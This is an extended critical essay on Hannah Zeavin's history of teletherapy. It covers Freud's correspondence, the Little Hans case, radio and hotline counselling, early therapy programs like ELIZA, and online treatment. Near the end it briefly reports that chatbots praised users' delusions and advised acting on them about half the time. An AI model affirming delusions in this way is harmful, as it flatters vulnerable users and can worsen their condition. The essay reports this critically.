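# Hannah Zeavin's "The Distance Cure" and the argument that therapy was always mediated

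## What does it mean to say that therapy was always mediated?

*The Distance Cure: A History of Teletherapy*, published by MIT Press in August 2021, is by Hannah Zeavin, a historian of technology and of psychoanalysis at the University of California, Berkeley. Zeavin uses "teletherapy" to mean any therapeutic interaction conducted over a distance, and her cases run from letters in 1890s Vienna to video calls in 2020. Penguin Random House's catalogue entry for *The Distance Cure* lists an introduction, five chapters and a coda. The chapters cover Sigmund Freud's letters ("The Written Hour"), broadcasting ("Mass Intimacy"), telephone hotlines ("The Far Voice"), therapy programs ("Auto-Intimacy") and online treatment in writing ("Written Speech"). The coda, "When Distance Is Everywhere", is about the COVID-19 pandemic and is dated June 2020. Zeavin added it late. She told Charlie Williams, in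 an interview also called *The Distance Cure*, that the manuscript had just come through peer review when the lockdowns began. Her doctoral dissertation, which NYU Center for the Humanities' *Hannah Zeavin* describes, already contained the main thesis. So she did not devise the argument to defend therapy over Zoom, though many readers first used it for that purpose.

### Two people in a room

Zeavin opposes the ordinary picture of therapy, in which a licensed expert and a patient meet in an office at a fixed time and what passes between them is direct, or "pure", as David Tuller summarises it in MindSite News' *Can Virtual Therapy Meet Our Need for Intimacy?*. Psychoanalysts have held to this picture especially firmly. In psychoanalysis, the treatment Freud developed, the patient says whatever comes to mind and the analyst interprets it. Arribas-Ayllon (2023) writes in *Caring through things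 at a distance* that practitioners since Freud have insisted on the purity of physical presence, and some analysts regard a remote session as at best a disembodied simulation of a real one. In The Nation's *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, Danielle Carr adds the MIT scholar Sherry Turkle as an opponent whom Zeavin does not name. Turkle holds that talking to and through machines has damaged something essential in human relations. All these opponents see a telephone or a screen as coming between two people who would otherwise be in direct contact.

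Zeavin's explanation of how the picture took hold starts with an oddity in Freud. He constantly used media to explain the mind. He compared memory to a mystic writing pad, a toy slate that keeps faint traces of what has been erased, and described dreams as passing through a censor, like mail. He said the analyst should attend to the patient "as a telephone receiver is adjusted to the transmitting microphone", a line Benjamin Wurgaft quotes in Bookforum's *The Interpretation of Screens*. Freud also gave and received treatment by post. Yet in his letters, Zeavin told Williams, he tried to make the distance less intrusive, and he and his successors wrote about in-person sessions as if nothing stood between analyst and patient.

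She gives two reasons. Freud was fascinated by telepathy, in which thought passes from one mind to another with no medium, and psychoanalysis inherited some of that fantasy about what happens in the consulting room. He and his colleagues also feared being taken for charlatans, which makes sense for a young discipline that had grown out of hypnosis and whose founder wrote about the occult. Both reasons are claims about motive, but therapists also have practical grounds for preferring the room that involve no such fantasy. An addiction counsellor whom Arribas-Ayllon interviewed in 2020 said that without face-to-face meetings "60% of your tools" were gone, because he could no longer see that a client looked anxious. Zeavin's explanation accounts better for how little analysts wrote about treatment at a distance. Until recently, she told Williams, there was little beyond a few articles on telephone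 sessions in the 1980s.

### Two claims

"Always mediated" covers two claims, and they need different evidence.

Zeavin's conceptual claim is that all therapy is mediated, even between two people in one room. Freud at first laid his hands on patients as part of hypnosis. When he replaced this with talk, Zeavin told Emaline Friedman in a 2021 interview, a distance opened between therapist and patient that has been there ever since. Freud used that distance by having patients lie on a couch while he sat behind them, out of sight, partly because he disliked being stared at all day. In a 1913 essay he called the couch a remnant of hypnosis and insisted on it because it isolated the transference, in which patients redirect onto the therapist feelings and expectations formed in earlier relationships. Patients who cannot see the analyst's face have less evidence against what they imagine it shows.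 Zeavin calls this "the removal of the body", a phrase quoted in The Point's *Group Work*, even though both people are in the room.

The couch is part of what therapists call the frame, the fixed conditions of a treatment such as its place, hours, fee, furniture and rules of conduct. Zeavin counts the frame as mediation too. Her point is clearer when the frame changes. An essay in The Point describes its writer's therapy group, which moved from a rented room to the telephone and then to Zoom. In the room nobody drank water during a session, because taking a sip is an easy way to avoid a feeling, and nobody discussed the rule. On Zoom the group debated it, and the members kept drinking from their mugs even after the therapist asked them to follow it. The rule had shaped the sessions all along, but the members only talked about it after the medium changed.

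Zeavin's starting date is a little odd. If a medium is whatever carries communication between two people, then a hand laid on a patient is also a medium, and the conceptual claim that therapy was always mediated needs no starting date. But when Freud stopped touching his patients, the treatment did begin to depend on the distance between analyst and patient.

Zeavin's historical claim is that therapists have used telecommunications (the post, the telephone, radio and computer networks) from the beginning. Her later essay *Protective Distance* restates the thesis, calling teletherapy "at least as old as psychoanalysis itself". Her evidence from the founding years is Freud's correspondence with his colleague Wilhelm Fliess and with the father of a boy known as Little Hans. Her claims about these letters vary in strength. She told Friedman that Freud brought psychoanalysis and "tele-analysis"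 into being together, but told Williams that his letters were precursors to "true teletherapy".

The historical and conceptual claims don't imply each other. In-person sessions could be mediated even if no analyst had ever written to a patient, and Freud could have treated people by letter even if talk in a room were perfectly direct. Archival evidence could count against the historical claim but hardly against the conceptual one, which is nearly true by definition if "medium" includes speech, furniture and fees. The test of the conceptual claim is whether it explains anything about therapy. In the book, the two claims support each other. If in-person therapy is also mediated, distance is no reason to leave letters and hotlines out of the history of therapy. Remote therapy, where the medium is easy to see, suggests what to look for in the room. This is why Zeavin describes teletherapy as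 therapy's "shadow form".

### From dyad to triad

Zeavin's best-known statement follows from the conceptual claim. People think of treatment as dyadic, between patient and therapist, she writes, "but it has always been triadic" (p. 139), with the medium as the third element. Strong (2021), a counselling psychologist, places the sentence at the start of a review of the book.

The argument starts from the premise that therapy, once it no longer involves the laying on of hands, consists of communication. Communication needs a medium, and every medium makes some things easy and others hard, which media scholars call its affordances. The couch hides a face, the telephone carries only a voice, and a letter gives its writer time to think. Each therefore produces what Zeavin calls "medium-specific forms of relating" (p. 5). On the same page, she describes her subject as what happens when an "explicit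 third" enters the relationship. The word "explicit" matters because in an office the third is already present but goes unmentioned. Media "first facilitate" treatment "and then are put out of mind" (p. 58, quoted by Ellcessor in *Book Review*), so when the medium works well, therapy looks like a meeting of two.

If this is right, moving a session from the office to the telephone replaces one medium with another, rather than introducing a medium between two people who had none, so it makes sense to ask what the replacement changes.

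It also helps explain why telepathy, a fantasy of direct contact, keeps turning up in the history of remote treatment, where one would least expect it. A colleague of Zeavin's who first worked remotely in the pandemic told her that noise-cancelling headphones made the sessions feel like telepathy. Strong observes, with some scepticism, that Zeavin also likens Freud's letter writing to telepathy, since he conjured up his reader as he wrote. In both cases the person relies heavily on the medium but has stopped noticing it.

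When the medium fails, everyone notices, and the failure becomes part of the treatment. Zeavin told Friedman that she had begun to study how differently people react to dropped calls and frozen screens. In the therapy group described in The Point, silence in the room could mean many things, but silence on the telephone raised the fear that everyone had gone. When the writer's battery died mid-session, the writer panicked, thinking the others must be alarmed, but they had guessed what had happened and were largely unfazed. A therapist whose patient expects to be abandoned would have to treat a dead line as material for the therapy, much as if the therapist had arrived late.

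The publisher's description at Penguin Books Australia gives "communication technology" as the third party in the triad. An ordinary office session has no obvious third party in that narrow sense, so therapy would not always have been mediated. The triad holds for all therapy only if the medium includes speech, the couch and the rules of the therapy hour.

### Distanced intimacy

If all therapy involves distance, then distance cannot mean a lack of contact. Zeavin writes on page 18 that "Distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is". A therapist who answers a letter with care is present despite being far away, while one who sits a metre from the patient and does not listen is absent in the sense that matters for treatment. Critics who equate a remote therapist with a missing one overlook this distinction.

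Zeavin calls the closeness that arises across a gap "distanced intimacy". It "stipulates a distance it must then cross" and also keeps that distance up "as a shield enabling safe disclosure" (p. 20). The two parties have to work to reach each other, but the distance also protects the patient, who can say things that would be unbearable to say face to face. Zeavin told Williams that she thinks of distance as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a substance that is both poison and remedy, which explains the double meaning of her title.

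Distanced intimacy differs from telepresence, a term Arribas-Ayllon takes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, who used it in 1980 for the experience of being present in a distant place. Someone operating a robot arm by remote control, for example, may feel present where the arm is. In distanced intimacy, as Arribas-Ayllon reports Zeavin's distinction, the sense of presence elsewhere never overrides the sense of being where one is. The patient on the telephone feels close to the therapist but still knows that she is alone in her own kitchen, and knowing this makes her feel safe. This is compatible with page 58, where the medium is forgotten, because a patient can forget the receiver in her hand and still remember that nobody can see her.

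Arribas-Ayllon connects the idea with the online disinhibition effect, people's tendency to hold back less online than in person. Zeavin warned Friedman that remote contact can be too intimate as well as not intimate enough. A therapist on a video call sees the patient's face in constant close-up, with the patient's home behind it.

### The patient who went back to e-mail

In the 1990s, some patients who could not bear to visit a therapist found one online. Zeavin told Williams about one who, after years of intimate contact through the computer, came in for a session at her therapist's urging. She could not do the work of therapy face to face, so the two immediately returned to digital treatment.

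The patient is very probably Martha Ainsworth, whose own account in *ABCs of Internet Mental Health Services* matches closely. A version of it also closes a 2002 collection of case studies that Taintor reviewed in *e-Therapy* (2003). Ainsworth was in despair while travelling for work, and spent two hours one night in a hotel room looking for a therapist on the web. She passed over a site that hid its therapist's name, one that required her address and credit card number, and one that sold answers to single questions. The site she chose gave the therapist's licence number and office address, and asked for no identifying detail except her e-mail address. His first reply set out the ground rules, so the treatment had a frame from the start.

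The patient and her therapist lived five states apart. She wrote late at night and he answered within hours. She says that because she had no face to picture, he existed inside her head and went about with her all day. She revealed her city and surname gradually and withheld her telephone number for longer, because she needed that distance to keep talking. The transference came through in writing. After sending an angry message, she was sure he would drop her, and he replied that they were "in the present, not your past". Eventually they spoke by telephone, and nine months later they met. He was as warm and perceptive in his office as in his e-mails, but she says "there were things I could not say", and when she got home she wrote them all in e-mail.

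This example meets every part of Zeavin's definition. The therapist and patient had to communicate across a distance and did so, and when they removed that distance, the patient lost the means of speaking freely. This makes it hard to argue that physical proximity always brings people closer.

The memoir is more mixed than Zeavin's summary. Ainsworth met this therapist perhaps half a dozen times in five years. She later began weekly office sessions with another therapist, to whom she felt very close, but still used e-mail for whatever she could not say in his presence. The accounts also differ on timing. CBS News' 2000 report *Online Therapy?* puts the first meeting after the two years of daily e-mail, which is closer to Zeavin's version. Ainsworth was also an unusual patient. She had spent thirteen years in online communities before she looked for a therapist there, she later ran a website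 about online therapy, and CBS News described her as one of the few recipients of online therapy willing to discuss it in public. Even she told the network that almost everybody agreed "you can't do actual psychotherapy on the Internet", though it could still help. Her case shows that some people speak more freely at a distance, but it doesn't show how common this is.

Zeavin does not claim that remote therapy is good. She told Williams that her book is "in no way evangelising" for it, and some of the treatments it covers did harm. When Friedman raised Talkspace, an app that connects paying users with therapists, Zeavin said that "worried" was too soft a word for her view of such services. She also does not argue that a remote session equals one in person. Wurgaft thinks she is wise to avoid that question, since nobody can answer it without first defining mental health. Her remarks on it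 are not perfectly consistent. She told Friedman that teletherapy "certainly can be" a lesser form of care, but told Williams that it "certainly is not lesser, but configured quite differently". It is safest to read the second remark as being about kinds of relationship. A claim about how well patients do would need evidence on outcomes, which Tuller notes is not the book's main concern.

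## Do Freud's letters show that therapy began at a distance?

Zeavin bases her historical claim about the founding years of psychoanalysis on two sets of letters. From 1897 Freud studied his own dreams and memories and wrote about them to Wilhelm Fliess, an ear, nose and throat doctor in Berlin. In 1908 he directed the treatment of a small boy in Vienna, largely through written reports from the boy's father. Zeavin also uses the comparisons with communication media that recur in Freud's theoretical writing.

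### The letters to Fliess

Freud first wrote to Wilhelm Fliess on 24 November 1887 to discuss a patient, Mrs A., who had trouble walking. Freud Quotes' *The Origins of Psychoanalysis* (2016) reproduces the letter's opening, in which Freud also confesses that he hopes to continue the relationship. By the following May Mrs A. was better and wanted to spend the summer at the spa in Franzensbad, but Freud recommended a water cure in the mountains. She asked him to let Fliess decide, and Freud put the question to him in a letter of 28 May 1888. In the same letter he remarked that a woman was lying hypnotised in front of him, which let him go on writing in peace. The scene fits Zeavin's distinction between distance and absence rather well, since Freud was paying more attention to Fliess in Berlin than to the patient in the room.

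Zeavin's claim concerns Freud's self-analysis, not a doctor's request for a colleague's advice about a spa, which is not psychotherapy. She holds that the letters to Fliess were the analysis and that Fliess was the object of Freud's transference, whereas the usual view is that Freud analysed himself alone and reported the results to Fliess. Benjamin Wurgaft, in Bookforum, describes her version as a normal analysis that happened to go through the mail.

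Zeavin's argument implies that Freud needed Fliess in particular as his reader, while the usual view implies that he could have reached the same results by keeping a diary. Some of the surviving letters support Zeavin. On 7 July 1897 Freud told Fliess that something deep in his own neurosis was working against his understanding of neuroses, and that Fliess was somehow involved in it. He suspected that his recent inability to write was meant to obstruct their communication. If a patient said this about an analyst, the analyst would take it as a sign of transference. On 14 November Freud wrote that he could analyse himself only with knowledge gained from outside, as a stranger would, and that true self-analysis was impossible. This counts against the view that he analysed himself unaided, but he did not say that Fliess supplied that outside knowledge.

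Wurgaft calls Zeavin's reading intriguing and notes that she relies on it heavily, but he thinks the surviving letters need closer reading to establish whether it is true. Closer reading can't fully settle the question, because Freud burned Fliess's letters, and Zeavin herself describes the record as partial for this reason. Freud's side of the correspondence can show transference, which is something a patient does. But an analyst also has to respond to the transference, by interpreting it or by declining the role the patient assigns, and the replies that would show whether Fliess did this are gone. The surviving letters can therefore support the claim that Freud worked on himself by writing to a distant reader, but they can't show that Fliess treated him.

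Wurgaft thinks that even without Zeavin's reading, the correspondence suggests that teletherapy was always a potential within psychoanalysis. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it does not show that the letters were the first case of remote treatment.

### How the treatment of Little Hans worked

The second set of letters is easier to check, because Freud printed long extracts from the father's reports in *Analysis of a Phobia in a Five-Year-Old Boy* (1909). Freud already counted both parents among his closest adherents, and the father had been sending him notes on Hans since before the boy was three, because Freud had asked friends and pupils to observe their children. Blum reports in *Little Hans* that the mother was very likely a young woman whom Freud began treating in the summer of 1897 and described in a letter to Fliess.

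In January 1908 Hans, then four and three-quarters, became afraid that a horse would bite him in the street. Before long he would hardly go past the front door. His father talked to him at home, on walks and in trains, wrote down the conversations and sent them to Freud with his own interpretations. Freud looked for a pattern and told the father what to explain to the boy or ask him next, and the father reported how Hans responded. Freud eventually concluded that the horse stood for the father. In his view, Hans loved his mother, saw his father as a rival and feared punishment for wishing him away.

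Hans knew about the letters and contributed to them. When he asked why his father was writing things down, his father said the notes were for a professor who could take away Hans's "nonsense", the boy's word for his phobia. Hans suggested that the Professor could write to them with any questions and they could write back. Later he dictated passages himself, and asked whether the nonsense would soon be over if he wrote everything to the Professor. In April he admitted that he would rather his baby sister were not alive. His father objected that a good boy doesn't wish such things. Hans replied that it was still good to think it, "because you can write it to the Professor". Freud added in a footnote that he could wish for no better understanding of psychoanalysis from any adult.

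This exchange is the best evidence in the case for Zeavin's argument. The parent in the room disapproved of the thought, but Hans felt free to voice it because a reader elsewhere would want to know. It is an early example of what she calls distanced intimacy, although Freud believed that on another occasion Hans was only pretending to enjoy writing to him.

### What passed by letter and what in person

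Zeavin told Williams that Freud conducted the Hans case "almost entirely by letter". Danielle Carr writes in The Nation that he conducted it entirely by letter and met Hans only once. The evidence in the case history is more mixed.

| Date in 1908 | What happened | How |
|---|---|---|
| January | The father describes the new fear and says he will call on Freud the next day | Letter, probably followed by a visit |
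| March | The father sends further reports | Letter |
| 30 March | Freud questions Hans and tells him that he is afraid of his father | In person, with father and son |
| From 30 March | The father reports almost daily | Letter |
| 8 April | Freud suggests why a horse's kicking feet frightened Hans | In person, with the father |
| May | The mother writes of Hans's recovery, and the father sends additions and corrections | Letter |

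Zeavin is right about how much of the treatment happened at a distance. Freud spoke with Hans only once during it, though he already knew the boy. But he thought that this short conversation changed the course of the case. Hans had said that he was bothered by what horses wear in front of their eyes and by the black around their mouths, and neither Freud nor the father had made anything of it. With the two of them sitting in front of him, Freud thought of the father's eyeglasses and moustache, and told Hans that he was afraid of his father. Freud later wrote that this fear had been the "chief obstacle to the analysis" until he removed it in his consulting room. The father noted the first real improvement on 2 April, three days after the visit.

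The published case history is also one-sided evidence of a correspondence, since it contains many letters to Freud but none from him, though he probably wrote back. Freud says that he "arranged" things with the father or "suggested" them, usually without saying whether in person or by letter. When he does give the occasion for his advice, it is a visit.

Moreover, Hans's father, who lived with him, carried out the treatment. Freud insisted that nobody else could have persuaded the boy to talk, and that the method worked here only because one man was both father and physician. A modern clinic might call this remote supervision. It still falls under Zeavin's definition of teletherapy, since Freud gave his guidance from a distance and meant it to cure. It fits less well with her description of Freud's analysis by letter, quoted by MindSite News, as something that "dissolves the walls of the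 consulting rooms" and brings help to people at home. Hans did get most of his treatment at home, but the part that Freud considered decisive took place in Freud's consulting room.

### Did the father supply the answers?

Carr objects that the father fed Hans his lines and then sent them to a pleased Freud as proof of Freud's theories. In support, Carr cites "a rigorous 1963 paper" without naming it. This is almost certainly an essay by the behaviour therapist Joseph Wolpe and the psychologist Stanley Rachman, reprinted in Rachman's edited volume *Critical essays on psychoanalysis* (1963). The essay was first published in 1960 in the *Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease*, according to the entry for a later reprint, *Psychoanalytic 'Evidence'* (1973). Carr describes the paper as combing through a correspondence archive, but a critic of the father's methods doesn't need an archive, because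 Freud printed the father's questions.

The line Carr attributes to the father, about wanting Mommy to drop the baby in the bath, does not appear in that form in Freud's text. It seems to merge two conversations. On 11 April Hans said he was afraid his mother would let go of him in the bath. His father asked whether he had perhaps wished that she would let go of his sister, and Hans said yes. On 14 April the father began a sentence about the baby falling into the water, and Hans finished it with "and die". The father then added that Hans would be alone with his mother. So the father did introduce the idea, as Carr says. By the second conversation Hans was doing more than absently agreeing, but he also knew what his father expected.

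In the case history, Freud complained that Hans's father was "asking too many questions" and pressing his own line of inquiry. He conceded that the case was weaker as evidence because Hans was presented with thoughts he had shown no sign of having, but answered that analysis is a treatment, meant to change something rather than prove it. He also claimed that he had kept some of his expectations from the father, who therefore could not have prompted Hans to produce the expected material. Freud could take this precaution only because someone else was asking the questions, but it was a weak one, since the father knew Freud's theories well and was already using them to interpret Hans's fantasies.

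Carr then asks whether the case implies that some forms of mediation work less well than others. The case can't settle this, because Freud himself made the most leading remark in it, face to face with Hans. He told Hans he had known, long before the boy was born, that a little Hans would come whose love for his mother would make him afraid of his father. On the way home Hans asked whether the Professor talked to God. Suggestion was at least as strong in the consulting room as in the father's questioning, which was also done in person.

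Working by letter did add a different weakness, because Freud depended on the father's reports. The father wrote that Hans had a fairly quiet spell after the first explanations and went for daily walks. In his postscript, he admitted that this remission had been less complete than he might have made it seem, and that Hans had gone out only under compulsion and in great anxiety.

This objection doesn't refute the claim that remote treatment existed in 1908. A badly conducted treatment by letter is still a treatment by letter, and Zeavin's history can accommodate therapies that failed. The objection does weaken a further claim, which Carr quotes, that letters and in-person sessions were "not identical" but could serve "similar aims". Carr accepts this for Freud's study of himself and finds it harder to defend for Hans. Hans certainly recovered. By early May he was walking in the park, and in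 1922 he visited Freud as a healthy nineteen-year-old who remembered nothing of the analysis. But Freud himself wrote that childhood phobias are very common and fade over months or years. Hans also gave a simpler explanation for his phobia. He said it began when he saw a bus horse fall down and kick, and his mother confirmed that the anxiety broke out straight afterwards. A child who was slowly getting over a fright would have improved in much the same way.

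The date of the case matters more to Zeavin's argument than the father's leading questions do. By 1908 psychoanalysis had been in use for over a decade, and Freud could already write of its "classical technique", which he says the father, in some perplexity, tried on Hans. The case shows that Freud was willing early on to depart from his usual method for one child, with a trusted intermediary, but it can't show that therapy began at a distance. That claim depends on the letters to Fliess, and half of that evidence is missing.

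Carr reads the chapter as an argument from authority, in which remote therapy must be as legitimate as in-person therapy because Freud treated people both in person and at a distance. Freud's example can't show that a treatment is any good. But his example is a fair reply, as Carr grants, to critics who say that distance corrupts the original form of psychotherapy, because they are appealing to Freud's practice themselves.

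### Telephones, censors and writing pads

The Freud Museum, in its summary of a talk by Zeavin, distinguishes Freud's metaphorical use of media from his "real use" of them in treatment. Carr thinks the book sometimes conflates the two, and asks what the metaphors prove. They are not evidence of remote treatment, because using a medium as a metaphor doesn't show that Freud treated anyone through it.

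The three comparisons may still show how Freud thought about communication, but two of them concern a single person. The mystic writing pad is a model of memory, and the censored post is a model of how a wish gets past the defences of the dreamer's own mind. Only the telephone comparison, from 1912, is about analyst and patient. As Wurgaft sets it out, the receiver "converts back into sound waves the electric oscillations" on the line, and the analyst likewise reconstructs the patient's unconscious from what the patient says. Freud was describing two people in one room, and he thought that what passed between them needed decoding. This supports Zeavin's conceptual claim that talk in a room is mediated too.

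The couch is better evidence than any of these comparisons, since Freud used it with patients and explained why in the 1913 paper. It isolated the transference and spared him his patients' stares. Wurgaft notes that it also helped him listen with what he called evenly suspended attention, without fixing on anything in particular. Freud could have sat facing his patients, but he thought the treatment went better without face-to-face contact. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that more contact always makes therapy better. But the couch doesn't show whether therapy began by post, since the analyst sat just behind the patient's head.

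Wurgaft has tried both the couch and the telephone. He spent nearly twenty years on a couch in Berkeley until his analyst closed the office early in the pandemic, and now he lies down at home and calls. He finds that the telephone also narrows the relationship to a voice. For him as a patient, the two are alike in one important way, since he can't see his analyst in either. The analyst loses more, because he could at least watch his patient from behind the couch.

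## What changed when the medium changed?

A letter or a telephone call still connects one patient with one therapist, but most of the media in Zeavin's later chapters change who takes part as well as how far apart they are. In her interview with Williams, she calls the resulting ways of relating "genres of distanced intimacy". Two chapters, "Mass Intimacy" and "Auto-Intimacy", are named after these genres.

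### Radio and mass intimacy

David Tuller writes in MindSite News that the British psychoanalysts Susan Isaacs and Donald Winnicott gave advice through magazine columns and radio broadcasts during the Depression and the Second World War. Winnicott's wartime broadcasts were for mothers raising children alone because of the war, few of whom could have afforded an analyst. He wrote his scripts in words he could speak easily and delivered them in the style of a fireside chat. Mothers could listen at home for free, but the broadcasts were one-way, so they couldn't ask him about their own children.

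Zeavin calls Winnicott's relationship with his listeners "mass intimacy". The phrase sounds contradictory, since he knew nothing about any particular listener. Any intimacy was on the listener's side, in her feeling that he was talking to her. It therefore fits only half of Zeavin's definition of distanced intimacy, in which distance also shields the person who discloses something. Winnicott's listeners had nothing to disclose and no way to do so.

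Call-in shows let people disclose their problems again. From the 1970s to the 1990s several women therapists hosted them, including Laura Schlessinger, a conservative who offered distressed callers "family values" as the cure. Callers spoke to the host by telephone, and thousands of radio listeners heard advice about a stranger's marriage that they could apply to their own. Zeavin's third case, *The Voice of Fighting Algeria*, is harder to recognise as therapy. Danielle Carr describes it in The Nation as a programme that unified the movement against French colonial rule. The closeness that mattered was presumably among the listeners, and no therapist had to be involved.

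These three programmes came out of very different kinds of radio. Winnicott spoke on the BBC, a public broadcaster that carried no advertising. Schlessinger worked in American commercial radio, where a host has to hold an audience, and the Algerian programme belonged to one side in a war. Schlessinger's scathing answers may owe more to commercial radio than to radio as such. Ellcessor objects that the chapter "glides between" national and economic differences in radio "as technology and industry", but treats this as a gap rather than a fault, which seems too generous. Zeavin argues that the medium shapes the relationship, so it matters whether "the medium" is a voice on the radio or the institution that pays for the voice. She could reply that her wide sense of "medium" includes the institution, but then the chapter is about several media.

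### The hotline and the intimate stranger

In 1953 Chad Varah, an Anglican vicar in London, set up a telephone counselling service to prevent suicide and advertised its memorable number in the national newspapers. Arribas-Ayllon recounts an unexpected response, with calls from all over the country and offers from volunteers to answer the telephones. The service grew into the Samaritans, the first 24-hour helpline.

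Bernard Mayes, a gay Anglican priest, founded one of the first American suicide hotlines in San Francisco in 1961, when the city had a very high suicide rate. Psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as a mental disease, which gave gay people in despair a good reason to avoid them. The hotline became in effect a ministry to the city's queer community.

Zeavin calls the hotline "psycho-religious" in origin and intent, according to a summary of her chapter by CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, technology and medicine. She thinks historians have been wrong to treat it as a secular service. But its founders broke with pastoral care, since the person answering was usually a volunteer with no more authority than the caller. They removed almost everything from the therapeutic setting except speech and listening. Callers needed no appointment, paid no fee and didn't have to give their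 names. Anonymity protected them from being locked up for what they said, a real risk for anyone who told a psychiatrist about wanting to die.

The volunteer is Zeavin's "intimate stranger" (p. 111), someone who listens without adding anything personal and so leaves room for what the caller has to say. An analyst also gives little away, but has years to watch the patient's transference develop and to interpret it. A caller may speak to a volunteer once, for half an hour, and get somebody else the next night. Zeavin told Friedman that such care is bound to look different from the work of an analyst and patient who have met five times a week for a decade. She also warned against dismissing it as emergency care "where nothing really happens". Zeavin herself volunteered on and off for about six years at a crisis hotline in the San Francisco Bay Area.

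The hotline offered cheap, anonymous help from volunteers. Carr notes that its Protestant roots also made it a useful recruiting tool for the growing megachurches, which could staff the lines with hastily trained volunteers and draw in desperate callers. Carr wishes Zeavin had said more plainly which hotlines were good.

### From cure to contingent help

Throughout the book, Zeavin traces what its description calls a "metamorphosis from a model of cure to one of contingent help", and the hotline is the clearest case. Freud wanted to cure Little Hans of his phobia permanently, while a hotline volunteer wants to get the caller through the night. That help is contingent because it depends on who is on shift and whether the call gets through, and nobody promises more of it.

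The newer model differs from the older one but did not replace it. Help at a distance came to include much that never aimed at a cure, but therapists who worked by e-mail in the 1990s still treated some patients for years.

Zeavin connects the change with crisis. She told Friedman that teletherapy "almost always attends crisis", and vice versa. Her examples include the First World War, the 1918 influenza pandemic, the Second World War, the Algerian war, San Francisco's suicides and COVID-19. In *The Distance Cure* she calls teletherapy "often the emergency room of mental health care", a line that Williams put to her. In a crisis more people need help, and the usual places to get it may be closed, full or too far away.

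Several of her own cases fit this explanation badly, though. Freud did not need a public emergency to start writing to Fliess, and the first therapy program began as a demonstration in a computer laboratory. Cost explains at least as much. Zeavin writes that teletherapy exists largely because ordinary therapy is "excruciatingly expensive" for almost everyone, and she told Friedman that teletherapy was nearly always free or cheap until COVID-19. Its low cost makes it valuable to people who can't afford anything else but, as she went on to warn, also lets institutions push worse care onto vulnerable communities and call it access.

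### Therapy programs and auto-intimacy

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created ELIZA, a program that replied to typed sentences like a psychotherapist. It built its replies from words and patterns in what the user typed. In a sample conversation in the Los Angeles Times' *An AI chatbot may be your next therapist* (2023), a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA repeats this as a question, with "my" changed to "your". Weizenbaum wanted to show how little a machine had to do for people to feel they were having a meaningful exchange with it. But he was uncomfortable when the people testing the program seemed to be having emotional conversations with it, and he later called the idea of replacing a human therapist with a computer "perverse".

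Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist then at Stanford, did want to replace scarce and expensive clinicians. He designed a program called SHRINK to process patients quickly as they entered hospital. In one transcript that Carr reproduces, a user types "I hate you, you stupid machine" and, when prompted to say what they don't like about it, explains that a machine cannot experience what a person experiences. The program replies, "Tell me more about such feelings." Colby reported, with some puzzlement, that almost everyone who tried the program became annoyed and frustrated.

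On the page the two programs look similar, since both mostly turn a statement into a request for more. Zeavin explains the difference with what she calls auto-intimacy, in which people relate to themselves through a medium with no other person taking part. Diaries and mood-tracking apps work this way. She describes it as a "closed circuit of self-communication" (p. 133). ELIZA's users could enjoy it as long as they were content to hear their own words come back. The angry SHRINK user wanted somebody to understand, which self-communication can't provide.

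This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of two anecdotes. Different people used the programs for different purposes, and someone trying out a demonstration will forgive more flaws than someone who has been offered a machine in place of a doctor. To separate the effect of the program from the effect of what users were promised, a researcher would have to give both programs to similar people with the same introduction.

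Colby's later work suggests that a better promise was not enough. In 1991, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, he released *Overcoming Depression*, a home computer program designed for auto-intimacy that would make patients "experts in their own depression". The National Institute of Mental Health still cut the project's funding after a few years, because it had proved too hard to turn a prototype into a plausible substitute for a clinician. Colby predicted that private investors would fund the work once they saw how much money there was in "conversing computers". In 2020 mental health start-ups raised $1.5 billion.

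Zeavin links these programs to the rise of cognitive science in the 1970s, when therapists increasingly tried to "reprogram" a patient's thoughts and behaviour. This treatment suits a computer much better than psychoanalysis does. A program can set an exercise and check whether the patient has done it, whereas interpreting the transference requires somebody for the patient to have feelings about.

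Tuller describes automated therapy as turning patient, therapist and medium into a dyad with only one live participant. That is hard to reconcile with Zeavin's statement on page 139, six pages after the "closed circuit", that treatment "has always been triadic". Counting the programmer as an absent therapist would restore the triad, since Colby chose SHRINK's responses, but it would also make the author of a self-help book the reader's therapist. It seems better to keep the broader claim that therapy is always mediated, which certainly covers therapy by program, and to limit the triadic claim to therapy involving two people.

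By the same test, if Fliess did nothing but receive Freud's letters, Freud's self-analysis was an early case of auto-intimacy and not of teletherapy.

Auto-intimacy now has far more users than Weizenbaum or Colby could have found. Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why* (2026) reports that roughly one in three American adults turns to chatbots for personal guidance. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) borrows Zeavin's term for what users described in interviews. Many treated the chatbot less as another person than as a container for feelings they were ashamed to show anyone, and one compared using it to shining a flashlight, whereas therapy turns on "all the lights". Unlike a diary, though, a chatbot can agree with its user. When Columbia psychiatrists sent chatbots prompts written to show delusional thinking, the chatbots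 praised the delusions and offered advice on acting on them about half the time. Auto-intimacy can evidently make a user's ideas worse, but it can also help. According to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Therabot, which Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson began developing at Dartmouth in 2019, is the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. Heinz pictures patients using such a chatbot for exercises they take home from a session, which would bring the therapist back and restore the triad. Zeavin was the guest on *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023), a podcast episode whose references include the case of an eating disorder helpline that fired its staff after they unionised, moved to a chatbot and then withdrew it.

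### Written speech and Talkspace

In the 1960s and 1970s many people expected computers to replace therapists. In the 1990s computers mostly connected patients with therapists, and with one another, through university message boards and "cyber clinics". Carr, writing in 2022, saw a parallel with more recent predictions of powerful AI, which had also "been proved wrong". That was a fair description of the therapy programs of the 1990s, but it is now out of date for AI, because machines can hold the conversations that Colby's programs could not.

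Zeavin calls the language of online treatment "written speech". She argues that e-mail and instant messages are a genre of their own, not a lesser form of talk or an ordinary letter. Patients could write late at night, as did one woman who returned to e-mail after meeting her therapist, and could delete a sentence before anyone saw it. The exchange was still quick enough to feel like conversation.

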